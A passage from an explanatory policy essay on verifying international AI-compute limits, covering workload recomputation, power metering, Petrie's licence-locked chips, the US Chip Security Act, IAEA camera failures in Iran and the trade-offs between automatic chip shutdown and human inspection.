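| Report to an authority | Government officials | Keep running |
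| Licence that runs out | The chip itself | Stop |

In recomputation, inspectors choose declared workloads at random and run them again on a protected machine to see whether the outputs match. If 1% of declarations are false, checking 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between chips, so a cheater could hide discrepancies of that size.

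However, inspectors cannot choose a workload that nobody declared. Gloria Z describes a way to reduce this problem by sending all encrypted traffic through a gateway, where inspectors pick packets at random. The operator must then show that each selected packet belongs to an earlier commitment and that the declared computation produces it.

Power meters can reveal undeclared work directly, because that work also uses electricity. If each GPU in the example draws 700 watts, all 10,000 draw 7 megawatts and the hidden 1% draws 70 kilowatts. Inspectors who could predict the site's power use to within 2%, or 140 kilowatts, would notice a 10% diversion but not a 1% one. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a given workload should need on given hardware as an open research problem.

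Other measurements can help inspectors check what the chips are running. Training and answering users' requests produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also have a GPU run a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. If the GPU is holding a different model in memory, it must load the declared weights first, and the result will arrive late. An operator who misreports the workload then has to make the power use, traffic and timing all match the false report.

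Baker and colleagues would supplement the instruments with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need less new technology than the other methods and could start sooner. But their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Monitoring gives governments information, but they still have to agree on what to do about it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes AI chips that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Researchers call the general idea offline licensing, because the chip checks the permission itself and does not need a live connection to the authority that grants it. In Petrie's design:

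1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. It generates a nonce, which its owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The chip verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

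Requiring chips to renew their licences would be more reliable than sending a remote "off" signal. The owner of a smuggled chip could block the signal by keeping the chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, but this would also block new licences, so the chip would stop working sooner.

Petrie would put thousands of these locks in each chip. Every lock would control a small but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, so an attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. One lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. The main design stores only a public key on the chip, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret to copy.

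This design is still theoretical, and having so many locks could also cause failures. If each chip had 10,000 locks, and each lock had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that keeps it shut, about 1% of chips would have at least one such fault. Petrie notes that a broken part anywhere on the chip would make the overall computation faulty, so an honest owner might have to replace the whole chip.

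A licence also limits how much a chip computes without restricting what software it runs. The authoriser could ask for a fresh attestation of the software before signing each licence. If the check failed, the chip would stop when its current allowance ran out, but a forged attestation would get it another licence.

Choosing how long a licence should last is also hard. Petrie suggests several days, which would give people time to repair a broken connection, use a satellite link or deliver the licences by hand. But the data centre in the example could reach 10^24 operations in 28 hours. With week-long licences, it could perform about six times that many before its chips stopped. Shorter licences would limit the damage from a violation, but would also turn more network faults into shutdowns.

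### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to adopting a milder rule for the chips it exports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to have some way to detect when AI chips end up in prohibited places such as China. Lawmakers introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it 42–0, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation.

The act is now part of the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The bill was not yet law on 9 December.

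Representative Huizenga of Michigan had offered a version in June, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the details since. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for the chips covered. The permitted mechanisms include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
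- periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips
- location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but they are promises by people, with no signature from the hardware.

If a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, the department may require a report to its Bureau of Industry and Security, but companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This comes close to a human fallback, because a failed check goes to officials who can investigate, and the repair period should filter out some false alarms. The chip keeps working in the meantime. The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or geofencing that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

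Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits. Unless inspections are random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, an operator can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The department could address it by requiring surprise visits.

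In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that NVIDIA's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits. Some form of tracking therefore seems feasible, although a determined smuggler might still defeat it.

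Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip was computing. The act also imposes one state's rules on others, and the June text does not apply to chips inside the United States. Beijing has denounced the act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An agreement between the United States and China would need checks that each could apply to the other.

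### When a nuclear inspector's camera fails

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with missing evidence for decades. After measuring a stock of nuclear material, they use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched it, so they do not have to remeasure everything at each visit. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can no longer assume that nothing changed, although the failure does not prove theft. They have to establish what happened to the material, typically by counting, weighing and analysing it again.

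This is harder when the camera was monitoring a production line. In June 2021, what Iran described as sabotage struck a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras there, and it told its board in September that one was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's recording was missing. Iran did not agree to replacements until December. In June 2022, it ordered the removal of 27 of the agency's cameras around the country.

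The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but could not establish how many others it had made without monitoring.

Verifying past computation would be more like the Karaj case than like re-weighing uranium. Inspectors can count the chips and seal the racks that hold them, but a finished computation leaves little behind except heat, some logs and perhaps a file of model weights, which the operator can copy and take elsewhere. If the network monitor fails for six hours, inspectors cannot go back and measure what the GPUs did during that time.

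Verifiers can calculate the most computation the GPUs could have done during an unexplained gap. In six hours, 10,000 GPUs at full speed perform about 2.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of the 10^24 limit. An agreement could count all unexplained time toward the limit, as if the whole site had spent it on a forbidden training run. One six-hour gap would be tolerable, but five would exceed the limit and could trigger a full inspection.

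The operator could reduce its total by letting inspectors recompute the work it claims to have done during the gap, which is the nearest equivalent to weighing the material again. This helps only if the operator kept the data and can show that it did not do the work at another time.

### Whether to stop the chips or send inspectors

The best argument for automatic shutdown is speed. A data centre that used all its GPUs for forbidden work could reach the limit in little more than a day, while the IAEA waited about six months to replace its cameras at Karaj. Licences also work on chips that inspectors cannot find or that the host government refuses to let them visit.

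A missing licence stops a chip whether the cause is cheating, a broken cable or a clerical mistake, and the chip might be running a hospital's systems. Human inspectors can find the cause before anyone loses a service. They can be slow, and a host state may mislead them, but their mistakes do not immediately switch off a country's computers.

A government that holds the signing keys could also refuse licences to a rival during a trade dispute or a war. A thief with the keys could license any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a verification tool can also enforce the rules.

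With only two states, however, every signing rule has a serious flaw:

| Signatures required | Can a state license its own chips? | Can its rival stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Either state's | Yes | No |
| Both states' | Only if its rival agrees | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Any two from the two states and a neutral party | Only if one of the others agrees | Only if the neutral party also refuses |

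The first rule places no limit on either state. The second lets each state shut down the other's AI industry, which few governments would accept. The third is more promising, but the neutral party would have to judge disputed cases, so people would still make the hardest decisions. The two states would also have to find a party that both trusted and neither could pressure.

The safer response depends on how fast a violation could do harm. If the likely violation is a hidden 1% that needs 116 days, monthly inspections would give people several chances to find it without stopping anything. The IAEA has traditionally planned its inspections similarly. It aimed to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month because a state could quickly turn them into a weapon.

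If all monitoring of a large data centre fails at once, 28 hours is probably too short for an inspection. A temporary halt would then be reasonable, with a small reserve allowance for hospitals and other essential services. The halt would require licences that last less than a day, a reliable backup route for delivering them, and inspectors who could reach the site soon enough to prevent a false alarm from causing a long shutdown.
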